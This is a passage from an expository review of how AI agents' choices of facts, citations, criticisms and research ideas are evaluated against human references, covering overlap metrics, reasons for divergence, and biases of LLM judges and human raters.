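The second row gives the highest result, $0.740 + 0.260 \times 0.818 = 0.953$. But it counts every matched criticism as correct, including those that were wrong, while counting only the unmatched criticisms that were right. Applying the same standard to both groups, as we should, gives $0.740 \times 0.844 + 0.260 \times 0.818 = 0.837$. Checking unmatched items doesn't always make an agent look better. Ordinary precision was about 10 percentage points too low as an estimate of the share of criticisms that were correct, but about 21 points too high as an estimate of the share that were fully positive.

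If these rates were the same for all AI reviewers, ordinary precision would also be nearly useless for comparing them. Increasing a reviewer's ordinary precision from 50% to 100% would raise its share of correct criticisms only from 83.1% to 84.4%, and its share of fully positive ones from 51.5% to 54.8%. Differences in validity between AI reviewers matter much more, and matching can't detect them.

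These calculations depend on the scientists' ratings, which were not always consistent. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They agreed on the level of significance only 59.9% of the time. The averages are more reliable than any single rating, but a different group of experts might rate a noticeably higher or lower share of the criticisms as fully positive.

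Kim and colleagues built this kind of correction into a benchmark, PeerReview Bench. Its precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that are fully positive, whether or not a human made the same criticism. Its recall counts only the human criticisms that experts rated fully positive, so an agent doesn't lose credit for leaving out weak ones. In the main study, three AI reviewers together recovered 46.3% of all human criticisms but 59.2% of the fully positive ones.

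This version of precision doesn't fall when an agent adds good criticisms. When Kim and colleagues let a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms per paper instead of five, the average number it made rose from 3.6 to 7.4. Its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%, while its precision stayed at around 95%.

However, the benchmark uses an AI judge in place of the scientists, and that judge seems too generous. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive, whereas the scientists gave that rating to 60.0%. The figures were 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Some difference is expected, because the benchmark used newly written reviews and slightly fewer papers. But GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini grew from about 10 points with the scientists to about 36 with the judge, which suggests that the judge favours some reviewers' criticisms over others'.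 Replacing matching with an automatic validity check may therefore remove one bias but introduce another.

### Extra criticisms of 20 computer architecture papers

Even a basic design choice can be hard to evaluate when nobody checks the unmatched items. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 of Wu's own submissions to computer architecture conferences. For each paper, ten AI reviewers with different specialities and styles, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote about 94 comments in total. The same model then compared these with the comments in the human reviews.

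Recall averaged 0.85. The AI reviewers raised 96% of the points human reviewers treated as major, but only 41% of the minor ones. These figures are much higher than Kim and colleagues', partly because the AI reviewers made many more comments per paper. Wu also used a looser matching rule, which counted "a related angle on the same comment" as a match.

On average, 29 comments per paper had no human counterpart. Wu calls them "false alarms" but suggests many may be real problems that the human reviewers never wrote down. Wu didn't check, so the right number of AI reviewers remains uncertain. With four reviewers instead of ten, the system made 38 comments, nine of them unmatched. Going from four to ten raised recall from 0.72 to 0.85 and lowered ordinary precision from 0.76 to 0.69.

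If Kim and colleagues' rates applied here, about 84% of the comments would be correct with either number of reviewers, so the larger panel would find more problems. If only 20% of the unmatched comments were correct, the share of correct comments would fall from 69% to 65% with the larger panel. Kim and colleagues' rates may not apply because their AI reviewers reported only their most significant criticisms, while Wu's had to produce five to ten comments each.

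User feedback suggests that a fair number of AI comments are unhelpful. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, collected votes on comments from OpenAIReview, a public tool that had produced 1,360 reviews. Positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 1.44 to 1, so about 41% were negative. Most complaints were about false positives and trivial points. People may be more likely to vote when a comment is very good or bad, so the 41% isn't an estimate of how many comments are wrong.

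Nguyen and colleagues also inserted errors into papers and counted how many the AI reviewers found, which measures recall without relying on a human review. The best system found 71.6% of the inserted errors. This method can't show whether the AI reviewers' other comments were mistakes, because the papers may already have contained errors.

Wu also checked whether overlap differed between accepted and rejected papers. There was no statistically significant difference in recall, precision, F1 or a version of recall that gave more weight to serious points. With only 20 papers, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference. The result is also weak evidence about whether overlap predicts the quality of a review, because acceptance is a judgment of the paper, not of the AI's review. An AI reviewer can match the human reviewers equally well whether they have few complaints about a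 strong paper or many about a weak one.

Measures that don't involve matching may be more informative about a paper. Wu's AI reviewers gave recommendations on a scale from −2 to 2, which averaged −0.23 for accepted papers and −0.43 for rejected ones. The average was negative for 19 of the 20 papers, however. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of stronger and weaker papers, judged by signals such as citations, awards and reviewers' scores. Their best system made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

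Wu's collection provides an unusual way to check the unmatched comments, because five of its 12 projects were submitted more than once and different people may have reviewed the later versions. If only an AI reviewer raised a problem with the first version, and a human reviewer raised it a year later, the AI comment was probably valid. If no later reviewer raised it, that would prove less, since the authors might have fixed the problem in the meantime, but comparing the drafts would show whether they had.

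## Why agents select differently from people

An agent's article may leave out a fact that a journalist used because the journalist learned it in an interview, because the agent was writing a shorter article, or because the agent's search failed. Recall falls by the same amount in each case, but only the failed search is clearly the agent's mistake. An evaluator therefore has to know why the choices differ before judging what a low overlap score means for quality.

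### Information the agent can't reach

People use sources that no search tool covers. A reporter can phone a witness, remember last year's dispute or read a report behind a paywall, while the agents in NewsAgent can find only text that Chien and colleagues took from published articles.

Researchers also learn about papers from the people they work with. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language processing, removed the sentences that contained citations, and had six language models write replacements citing the same number of works. Among citations whose authors they could trace through past collaborations, 7–10% of people's choices were self-citations or citations of a direct collaborator, compared with 0.5–1.6% of the models' choices. The models received each paper's title, venue and year but not its authors' names, so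 they had little way to identify work by the same researchers or their collaborators.

Whether it matters that an agent can't reach an item depends on why the person chose it. Leaving out a citation to a friend's marginal paper does no harm. But a researcher may know that a colleague's paper contains the one relevant experiment, and a reporter's interview may provide an explanation missing from the data, as the expert testimony did in the article on repair cafés. An evaluator should remove unreachable items from the reference when measuring how well the agent chose, but an editor deciding whether to publish the article should keep them, since readers miss the information even if the agent had no way to get it.

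### Different aims

Journalists seem to choose sources to fit a plan for the story. In *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles*, Spangher, Youn and colleagues (2024) worked with professional journalists to describe eight kinds of plan. They model the reporter as first choosing a plan, then finding sources for each of its categories. For a story about a factory closure, one plan might need people for and against the decision, and another might need statistics and a historian. An agent that receives only the topic has to guess which plan the reporter chose. If it picks a different plan, nearly all its sources can differ from the reporter's, even if none is a bad choice.

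Length limits also have a large effect on what agents select. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 papers at a time and asked for a short review or position piece. With no limit on citations, the models cited 22–27 of the 30. With a limit of ten, strong preferences appeared. The limit also affects the overlap score, because a longer list matches more items by chance. If a person cites ten of the 30 papers, an agent that cites 25 at random has an expected F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.33 for one that cites ten at random.

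Whether extra material helps depends on the reader. An evaluator can remove much of the difference between the agent's selection and the person's by giving the agent the same audience, purpose and length limit as the person.

### A preference for famous papers

Language models tend to cite papers that are already highly cited, probably because those papers appear more often in their training data. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues hid the details of the citations in 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest references from memory. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the human references. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

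Only about 17% of GPT-4's suggestions appeared anywhere in the original paper, and most of those were famous works. An agent can therefore score well on overlap by knowing famous works, and its score is a poor measure of whether it can find a good obscure paper.

An agent that favours famous papers can still choose relevant ones. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, collected 274,951 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers across many fields. These references also favoured highly cited work, but were about as close in content to the citing papers as the human references were. A preference for well-known work may even help in an introduction to a field, but it is harmful when the purpose is to find recent or neglected work.

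Liu and colleagues found that their models also preferred highly cited papers, especially in sentences that supported a claim. More worryingly, the models criticised other work less often than people did. People used 19% of their citations to contrast a work with their own or disagree with it, compared with 11–17% for the models. Where the human sentence drew a contrast, the model's replacement did so only 35–51% of the time, and in 13–31% of cases it supported the cited work instead. The opposite change, from support to contrast, happened in only 4–8% of cases.

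The models saw only one sentence on either side of the gap, so they sometimes couldn't know that the author disagreed with a paper. But that doesn't explain why they erred towards support so much more often than towards criticism. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed the pattern, so better access to papers isn't enough to fix it. A related-work section that presents a rival method as supporting evidence misleads its readers, even if it cites exactly the right papers (an F1 of 1).

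Models can also pick up habits from one group of people that another group doesn't share. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compares which sentences people and models think need a citation. It reports that people chose sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed" 58.7% of the time, and that Llama 70B and DeepSeek exceeded that rate by more than a quarter. It attributes the difference to the models' training data. The models differed from the people in the study partly because they agreed more often with Wikipedia's editors.

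### Similar choices by different models

Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether models still share preferences when signs of a paper's fame are hidden. They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, changed the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. They gave each model 120 random sets of 30 papers.

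All eleven models, from three companies, concentrated their citations on a few papers. Each model gave 23–30% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. Each model never cited between two and 20 of the papers, although it saw each of them about 30 times. The models also favoured much the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between how often two models cited each paper. They tended to prefer papers on core methods and theory to those on applications.

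Eight experts chose papers from 53 of the same sets. Their choices showed no detectable shared preference and overlapped with the models' choices by about three papers in ten, the level expected by chance. The models' choices overlapped with one another at twice the chance level. However, one expert completed 41 of the 53 sets. All the papers were also on the same topic and moderately well cited, so perhaps nearly any ten would have made an acceptable bibliography.

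The shared preference may therefore not harm a single review, but it could considerably harm a field if thousands of researchers use these models and the same papers are always left out. Using several models helps only a little, since more than half of the excess concentration remained in the best mixture the researchers found. The shared preference also makes it harder to identify core content by consensus, because agreement among eight of eleven models is much weaker evidence of a paper's importance than agreement among eight independent experts.

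### Story angles and research ideas

Choosing what a piece of work is about seems harder for models than choosing relevant material. *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared how journalists covered press releases with how language models would have covered them. The models suggested significantly less creative angles (directions for the story) and less creative sources. If a company announces a new factory, an obvious angle is how many jobs it will create, and an obvious source is the company's spokesperson. A journalist might instead ask what happened to the workers at the old factory. The obvious choices are fine for a brief announcement but poor for an investigation.

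Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but some of the weakness remains. Lin and colleagues found in 2026 that articles by human data journalists still had clearly better editorial angles.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of such choices, gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. It compared the proposals with papers people in those areas published in 2026. As a human ceiling, it measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The agents reached about 26% of this level for the works they cited and 18% for their ideas.

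The comparison somewhat favours the human papers, because their authors could read work that came out during 2026, which the agents could not search for. Zhong and colleagues say they can't reconstruct what each author had read. But lack of access probably isn't the main reason for the gap in ideas, because two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level for ideas, while four newer models that might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training reached 14%.

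The agents chose the same problems as people more often than they chose the same solutions. One 2026 paper, for example, dealt with models that waste time moving components into memory because they load different ones for different inputs. The researchers trained the model to reuse components it had loaded recently, while an agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which components it would need next. This difference doesn't show which approach would work better.

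Some of the difference between agents' and people's choices may come from the instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a new method at least 99% of the time, whereas people also published many analyses, datasets and tools. According to the prompt, a strong proposal covers a method and an implementation plan, and this may have discouraged agents from proposing other kinds of work.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether unmatched ideas were overlooked opportunities by having eleven reviewers score 192 documents from 0 to 100 without knowing who or what had written them. Half of the documents were proposals and half were 2026 papers, and half of each type had no counterpart of the other type.

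| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers, matched | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers, unmatched | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals, matched | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals, unmatched | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The figures for expected success support this, but the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differ by only 1.3 points. Most of the gap between agents and people also appears among matched ideas, so failing to match can't be the main reason the proposals scored lower. The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, and some may have marked down work they suspected came from an AI.

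Counting matches with human ideas was also a poor way to rank the models. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest overall rating, at 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but had the highest rating of the models, at 46.9, close to the human average of 49.5. So the model with the most matches can still be the lowest-rated, even if unmatched ideas are somewhat weaker on average.

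### Conventions and errors in the reference

An agent can also lose credit because the person who made the reference followed an arbitrary convention or made a mistake. *When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) shows this with 452 classical texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan. Editors had divided each text into short segments and paired each with its English translation. Metzger joined the English into one continuous passage, and AI systems had to work out which part belonged to each segment.

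Three systems built on the same language model recovered 93–94% of the editors' pairings. One made a single call to the model, another was an agent that could write code and check its work, and the third added a second model to review the agent's output. Three other language models judged every mismatch. By majority vote, they called 77% of the single call's mismatches defensible, and 88–90% of those from the two agent systems. The systems failed to match the editors on 6–7% of all segments, but the judges found errors in only 0.6–1.4%.

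A mismatch with human choices can be defensible. In one verse of the Dhammapada, a Buddhist scripture, the translator reversed two lines to make the English sound natural. The editors paired the lines by position, so each Pāli line is matched with the other's translation. All three systems paired them by meaning and lost credit for both. In some Tibetan texts, the editors put opening quotation marks at the end of the previous segment. Whether the agent had a statistically clear advantage over the single call depended on whether the scoring allowed for this choice.

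These mismatches are harmless, and sometimes the agent's answer is better than the reference. But the judges were three language models rather than specialists, and they agreed only modestly (kappa 0.37). One even called the pairings by meaning in the Dhammapada major errors. The 77–90% figure also shouldn't be applied to news or literature reviews, because Metzger's systems already matched nearly everything and the remaining cases were mostly disputes about boundaries. An agent that misses 70% of a journalist's facts has much more room for real mistakes.

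### Failures to find or use material

The same systems made plain errors on longer texts. Metzger gave them ten complete Pāli discourses as published online, including the translator's notes. The single call recovered 71.5% of the pairings, the agent 84.3% and the agent with a reviewer 92.1%. In one discourse, the reviewing model found that the agent had shifted the English for 63 consecutive segments by one position, which was a mistake rather than an editorial choice.

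When Metzger cut the discourses into chunks of about 850 words and gave each system the right chunk, all three recovered 93–94%. The chunks were shorter, had fewer irrelevant notes and always contained the answer, so the experiment doesn't show which difference helped most. But it does show that the systems could do the task, and that their low scores on whole documents were failures rather than differences in judgment.

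Other failures happen earlier or later in the work. An agent may miss the right item because of a poor query, or stop searching after a few results, as NewsAgent's two-step agents seem to have done. It may find the item and then drop it, as coding agents did with 18–43% of the reference code they had opened. A model that cites from memory can invent a paper. These failures are harmful when the missing item is essential, but overlooking one of 20 interchangeable facts does little harm.

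### How to tell the causes apart

An evaluator can first check whether the agent could have found the missing item by searching the agent's own database for the item's exact wording. If the item isn't there, the agent lacked access to it. If it is there but the agent's queries never returned it, the search failed.

Next, the evaluator can offer the item to the agent and see whether the agent uses it. The evaluator should mix it with other plausible items, because offering it alone would suggest that it belongs in the article. If the agent now uses the item, its search probably missed it before. If the agent still leaves it out, the evaluator can repeat the test with the human author's audience, purpose and length limit. If the agent then includes the item, it was probably working towards a different aim from the author's.

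Repeated runs show whether an omission was due to chance. In the study by Algaba and colleagues, GPT-4's reference lists for the same paper overlapped by 17% on average, so any one list was a poor guide to what the model would usually cite. If an agent includes an item in half its runs, independently, it has about a 3% chance of omitting that item from all of five runs, so an item missing from all five is probably one the agent rarely chooses. If other models also omit it, the omission may come from a tendency they share.

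Average scores can be stable even when individual choices vary between runs. When Zhong and colleagues generated a second set of 300 proposals for several agents, the matching scores changed by at most 0.44 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to explain a missing item therefore has to compare the items across runs, not just the scores.

Finally, experts can rate the items that only the person or only the agent chose, without knowing which of them chose each one. They should rate both sets, because a low rating for the agent's items means little if the person's items are rated just as low. Hiding the source should be easier with facts or references than with whole research proposals, whose prose style can reveal who wrote them.

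| Cause | Typical result of the checks | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The item isn't in anything the agent can search | Can weaken the work, but isn't a poor choice by the agent |
| Different aim | The agent uses the item once it has the same brief as the person | Depends on what the reader needs |
| Habit of the model | The agent sees the item but rejects it in most runs, and other models often do too | Depends on the habit; ignoring criticism is harmful, while citing classics may not be |
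| Convention or error in the reference | Experts accept the agent's choice or prefer it | Harmless |
| Failed search or dropped item | The item was available, and the agent uses it when offered | Harmful if the work needs the item |

Suppose a journalist used twelve facts and an agent found four of them, for a recall of 0.33. Three of the eight missing facts came from interviews, so the agent's recall among the available facts is 4 out of 9, or 0.44. The agent finds two more in some repeated runs and uses another two when someone offers them. It rejects the last fact every time, and experts who don't know where that fact came from call it unnecessary. Better searching could recover four of the missing facts, but a person would have to make the calls to get the three from interviews.

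## How the quality of a divergent output is judged

An agent can select different facts than a journalist does and still be judged to have done well, but that judgment can itself be wrong. Software tests, expert ratings, reader preferences and LLM judges each detect some faults and miss others.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether a patch works in the cases tested | Faults in untested cases, and code that is hard to maintain |
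| Expert ratings | False claims, weak arguments and gaps in the expert's own field | Faults outside that field, or ones that take hours to check |
| Reader preference | Whether a piece is clear, interesting and useful | Errors and omissions that readers don't know enough to notice |
| LLM judges | Poor structure, contradictions, and gaps that a scoring guide lists | Gaps that no guide lists, and the effects of the judge's own preferences |

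Tests are the most objective of the four, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include. If an online shop adds sales tax twice, a patch that corrects the tax only for the countries in the tests will pass. Experts can look for any kind of fault, but they often disagree. The scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues agreed on significance only 60% of the time. Articles and reports have no tests, and experts are expensive, so researchers mostly rely on LLM judges.

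### Random errors and consistent bias

NewsAgent's judge agreed with people 72% of the time. If a judge agrees with people at a rate $a$ and its errors are random, a true win rate $w$ appears as

$$w_{\text{observed}} = w\,a + (1-w)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the judge agrees with people at a rate of $a = 0.72$, a system that people prefer 60% of the time wins $0.60 \times 0.72 + 0.40 \times 0.28 = 54.4\%$ of the judge's comparisons. The main drawback of this smaller lead is that it takes a larger sample to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even split, an evaluator needs about 200 pairs with a perfect judge and about 1,000 with this one.

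A consistent bias is worse. Suppose people prefer agent A's articles 60% of the time, and agent B's articles are always longer. A judge follows people's preference on three quarters of the pairs and picks the longer article on the rest. Agent A then wins only $0.75 \times 0.60 = 45\%$ of the comparisons, so the judge ranks the agents in the wrong order, and more data won't fix this. Yet the judge agrees with people on 85% of all pairs, because people sometimes prefer the longer article too. A judge with 85% agreement can therefore be less useful than one with 72%, depending on the kind of errors each makes.

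### How an unreliable quality score hides a correlation

Random errors by the judge also make overlap look like a worse predictor than it is. Suppose the article with the higher F1 is truly better in 65% of pairs on the same story. A judge with 72% agreement and random errors would rate it better in only 57% of pairs.

For correlations, the standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

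$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{overlap}} \times R_{\text{quality}}}$$

The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same outputs. It is 1 if the measure has no random error. If the overlap score has a reliability of 0.7 and the quality rating has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between overlap and quality would appear as an observed correlation of only $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.5} = 0.35$. Averaging three independent ratings of each output would raise the reliability of the quality score to 0.75 and the observed correlation to 0.43.

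A low correlation between overlap and quality is therefore weak evidence that overlap doesn't predict quality, unless the researchers also report how reliable their quality scores are. But the formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A long article matches more of the journalist's facts by chance, and a judge may also score it higher for its length. In that case, the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

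### Preferences for length, position and the judge's own writing

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four LLM judges compare the summaries in pairs. When a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer summary 74% of the time, although the winner was on average about 13 or 14 words longer. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth of its article's length, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

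A longer summary may be better because it covers more, so the 74% may not all be bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations with 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. Three of the judges still favoured the longer answer, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. An evaluator therefore can't correct for length bias by the same amount for every judge.

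The order of the summaries also affected the verdicts. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the two summaries and allowed no ties, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Random verdicts would flip 50% of the time. The summaries were very similar, so the judges may have chosen by position when they saw little difference in quality. Letting judges declare a tie and having them reflect on each criterion before deciding reduced these inconsistencies by 44–65%.

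A judge may also favour text that it wrote itself. But a strong model may often choose its own answers because they are better, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline for its general tastes. Several of the most capable models clearly favoured their own answers, so choosing the strongest available judge doesn't solve the problem. Having the judges compare separate qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference, but only one of their four judges had also written summaries.

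*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that averaging across judges and reversing the order of the texts deal with differences between judges, but not with biases they all share. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 36 reported no test for bias and only one tested for a preference for longer texts.

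### Judges of long reports

Most of this evidence comes from short texts, and a 20-page report is harder to judge than a summary. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with experts on outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens. A judge's agreement with the experts could vary widely between sets of reports. With a scoring guide, GPT-5.2 matched the experts on 71% of comparisons between research reports from an older benchmark, but only 44% in a newer set that kept the reports' tables and figures. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 72% and 57%. A tie from the judge counted as wrong unless the experts had also tied, which may partly explain the low rates.

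The judges were especially inaccurate on insight. When asked which of two clinical systematic reviews was more insightful, GPT-5.2 matched the experts 41% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 46%, no better than guessing. Reference material helped some judges but not others. On the structure of scientific surveys, it raised Qwen3-Max's accuracy from 71% to 82% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 42% to 31%.

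The older benchmark in that comparison, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), consists of 100 research tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. For each task, the judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes its own criteria for comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well a report follows the instructions. It then scores the agent's report alongside a reference report, which serves as a standard of comparison. The agent doesn't have to cite the same sources or make the same points as the reference.

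Du and colleagues checked the judge against people on 50 of the tasks. Three experts scored reports by four agents on each task. The judge agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, while the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%. The judge's higher figure may only mean that its scores follow conventional taste more closely, not that it is better than an expert. Much of the disagreement may also come from the experts themselves. If each expert independently picks the better report with the same probability, an agreement of 68.4% implies that the probability is about 80%. Even a perfect judge would then agree with a single expert only about 80% of the time.

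The gap was wider in a smaller test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), where an LLM judge agreed with individual experts' verdicts on AI-written research reports 68% of the time and experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test used only ten pairs of reports, so the judge's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

The judge in *DeepResearch Bench* was far better at comparing agents than at comparing individual reports. Its average scores for the four agents correlated with the experts' at 0.995. Within a single task, the correlation averaged about 0.60, even after Du and colleagues excluded 13 tasks with inconsistent expert scores. The 0.995 is also weak evidence that the judge is good, because almost any judge that is somewhat better than chance can rank four agents of clearly different quality. When Du and colleagues simply told the judge to score each report, it agreed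 with the experts on only 58.9% of pairs, but the correlation across the four agents was still 0.989.

Self-preference may be a problem here too. The judge was a Gemini model, the reference reports came from Gemini's Deep Research agent, and that agent came first, with 48.9 points against 47.0 for OpenAI's. A slight preference for familiar writing could have produced a lead this small. Gemini was still a reasonable choice of judge, because it agreed with the experts about as often as judges from OpenAI and Anthropic did (68–71% of pairs).

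Readers also find long reports hard to compare. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) collected votes from 17 students and researchers on reports by three agents. The votes ranked the agents in the same order as an LLM judge did, though with three agents this would happen by chance one time in six. Several people voted on the same four questions, and on three of those questions their votes split evenly between two of the agents.

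### Surface quality and academic value

A quality score can also be reliable but measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepSurvey-Bench* that most tests of survey-writing agents measure surface quality, such as whether a survey is fluent, well organised and on topic. They developed seven criteria for academic value, including whether a survey compares methods critically, explains why their results differ and identifies gaps in the research. Three LLM judges scored AI-written surveys from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

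The surveys mostly scored above 4 for surface quality but below 4 for academic value. In a sample of 40 surveys, the two scores were weakly correlated.

| Surface measure | Correlation with academic value |
|---|---|
| Content quality | 0.36 |
| Outline quality | 0.24 |
| Reference quality | 0.20 |

Random error in the academic-value scores probably isn't the main reason for the low correlations, because agreement between judges and people on these scores was above 0.80 on average (Cohen's kappa). If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for attenuation would raise the correlation of 0.36 only to 0.45. But with only 40 surveys, the 95% interval around the 0.36 runs from about 0.05 to 0.60. The surface scores were also close together, which lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong.

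In *DeepSurvey-Bench*, the precision, recall and F1 for reference quality measure whether the cited papers support the survey's claims, not whether human authors cited the same papers. The 0.20 for reference quality therefore doesn't show how well overlap with a human reference list predicts academic value.

In another experiment, Zhang, Mao and colleagues had the agents revise 40 surveys with low academic value using the judges' feedback, without adding or removing any references. Scores rose on all seven criteria, while overlap with any human reference list stayed the same. How an agent uses its papers can therefore change a survey's judged value even when its choice of papers does not change. However, the same judges supplied the feedback and scored the revisions, so the agents may partly have learned what these judges score highly.

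High scores also didn't guarantee accuracy. Three people checked 400 claims from 40 surveys that had scored well on academic value. The cited papers didn't directly support 36 of the claims (9%).

### People preferred GPT-3's news summaries

The best-known case of low overlap and high ratings comes from *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022). The study compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with two earlier systems, BRIO and T0, whose training had included standard collections of news summaries. GPT-3 received only a short instruction, such as to summarise the article in three sentences. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three crowd workers read the summaries and chose the best. The researchers used ROUGE-L to measure overlap on older CNN and BBC articles that already had reference summaries.

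| System | CNN: chosen as best | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: chosen as best | BBC: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

GPT-3 had the lowest overlap and was the clear favourite for both CNN and BBC articles. Its summaries were about nine words longer than the runner-up's, but the difference in length correlated only weakly with the difference in votes (0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC), so length alone can't explain the preference. The workers often disagreed, however, and all three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

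Later work suggests that much of the problem was the references, which had not been written for this purpose. The CNN references were bullet points that accompanied the articles, and each BBC reference was the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's creators had removed from the text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate these references along with summaries by language models. The workers judged 37% of the BBC references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of GPT-3's summaries. Many of the opening sentences probably contained facts that appeared nowhere else in the text.

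Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. Raters found these summaries much better than the old references and about as good as GPT-3's. Systems with higher ROUGE-L against the old BBC references tended to be less faithful, but those with higher ROUGE-L against the freelancers' summaries tended to be more faithful. The 2022 result is therefore strong evidence against measuring quality by overlap with poor references, but weaker evidence against measuring it by overlap with what skilled people choose. It also applies less to NewsAgent, whose references come from complete articles that journalists wrote for readers.

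Even the old CNN references were useful for comparing large language models with one another. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues did this, models with a clear lead in ROUGE-L usually got higher ratings for relevance. ROUGE-L failed mainly when they compared these models with systems trained to imitate the references. Those systems had learned the references' style, which raised their overlap without making readers like their output more.

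*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces bad references with summaries by a language model. These are better written, but overlap then measures resemblance to that model's choices, and any fact the model tends to leave out will be missing from the references.

### Omissions that readers don't notice

Readers may also have preferred GPT-3's summaries because they couldn't tell what had been left out. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) tested several ways of judging summaries of the same 100 articles. Some crowd workers rated the summaries without seeing the article. Others saw the article and rated how well each summary covered the article's important information. The researchers also split each reference summary into short facts and had workers check how many of those facts appeared in each summary being judged.

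| Summary | Rating without the article (1–5) | Rating with the article (1–5) | Share of reference facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 26.8% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 36.7% |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 29.5% |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | n/a |

Seeing the article made almost no difference to the workers' ratings. Across 12 systems, including BART and BRIO but not GPT-3 or T0, ratings made with and without the article correlated at 0.93. Ratings made with the article also correlated with summary length at 0.88. If the workers had checked for missing information, the ratings with and without the article should have differed more. The workers seem to have judged mostly how the summary read and how much it contained. GPT-3's summaries got the highest ratings but included the smallest share of the reference facts.

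This shows that a reader's approval is weak evidence that nothing important is missing. GPT-3 may not have left out anything important here, because the CNN references were poor and some of their facts may not have mattered. But suppose an agent writes a clear, well-structured article about a new drug and doesn't mention that researchers stopped one of its trials after two patients died. A reader who has never heard of the trial won't notice the omission, and an LLM judge that sees only the article may not either.

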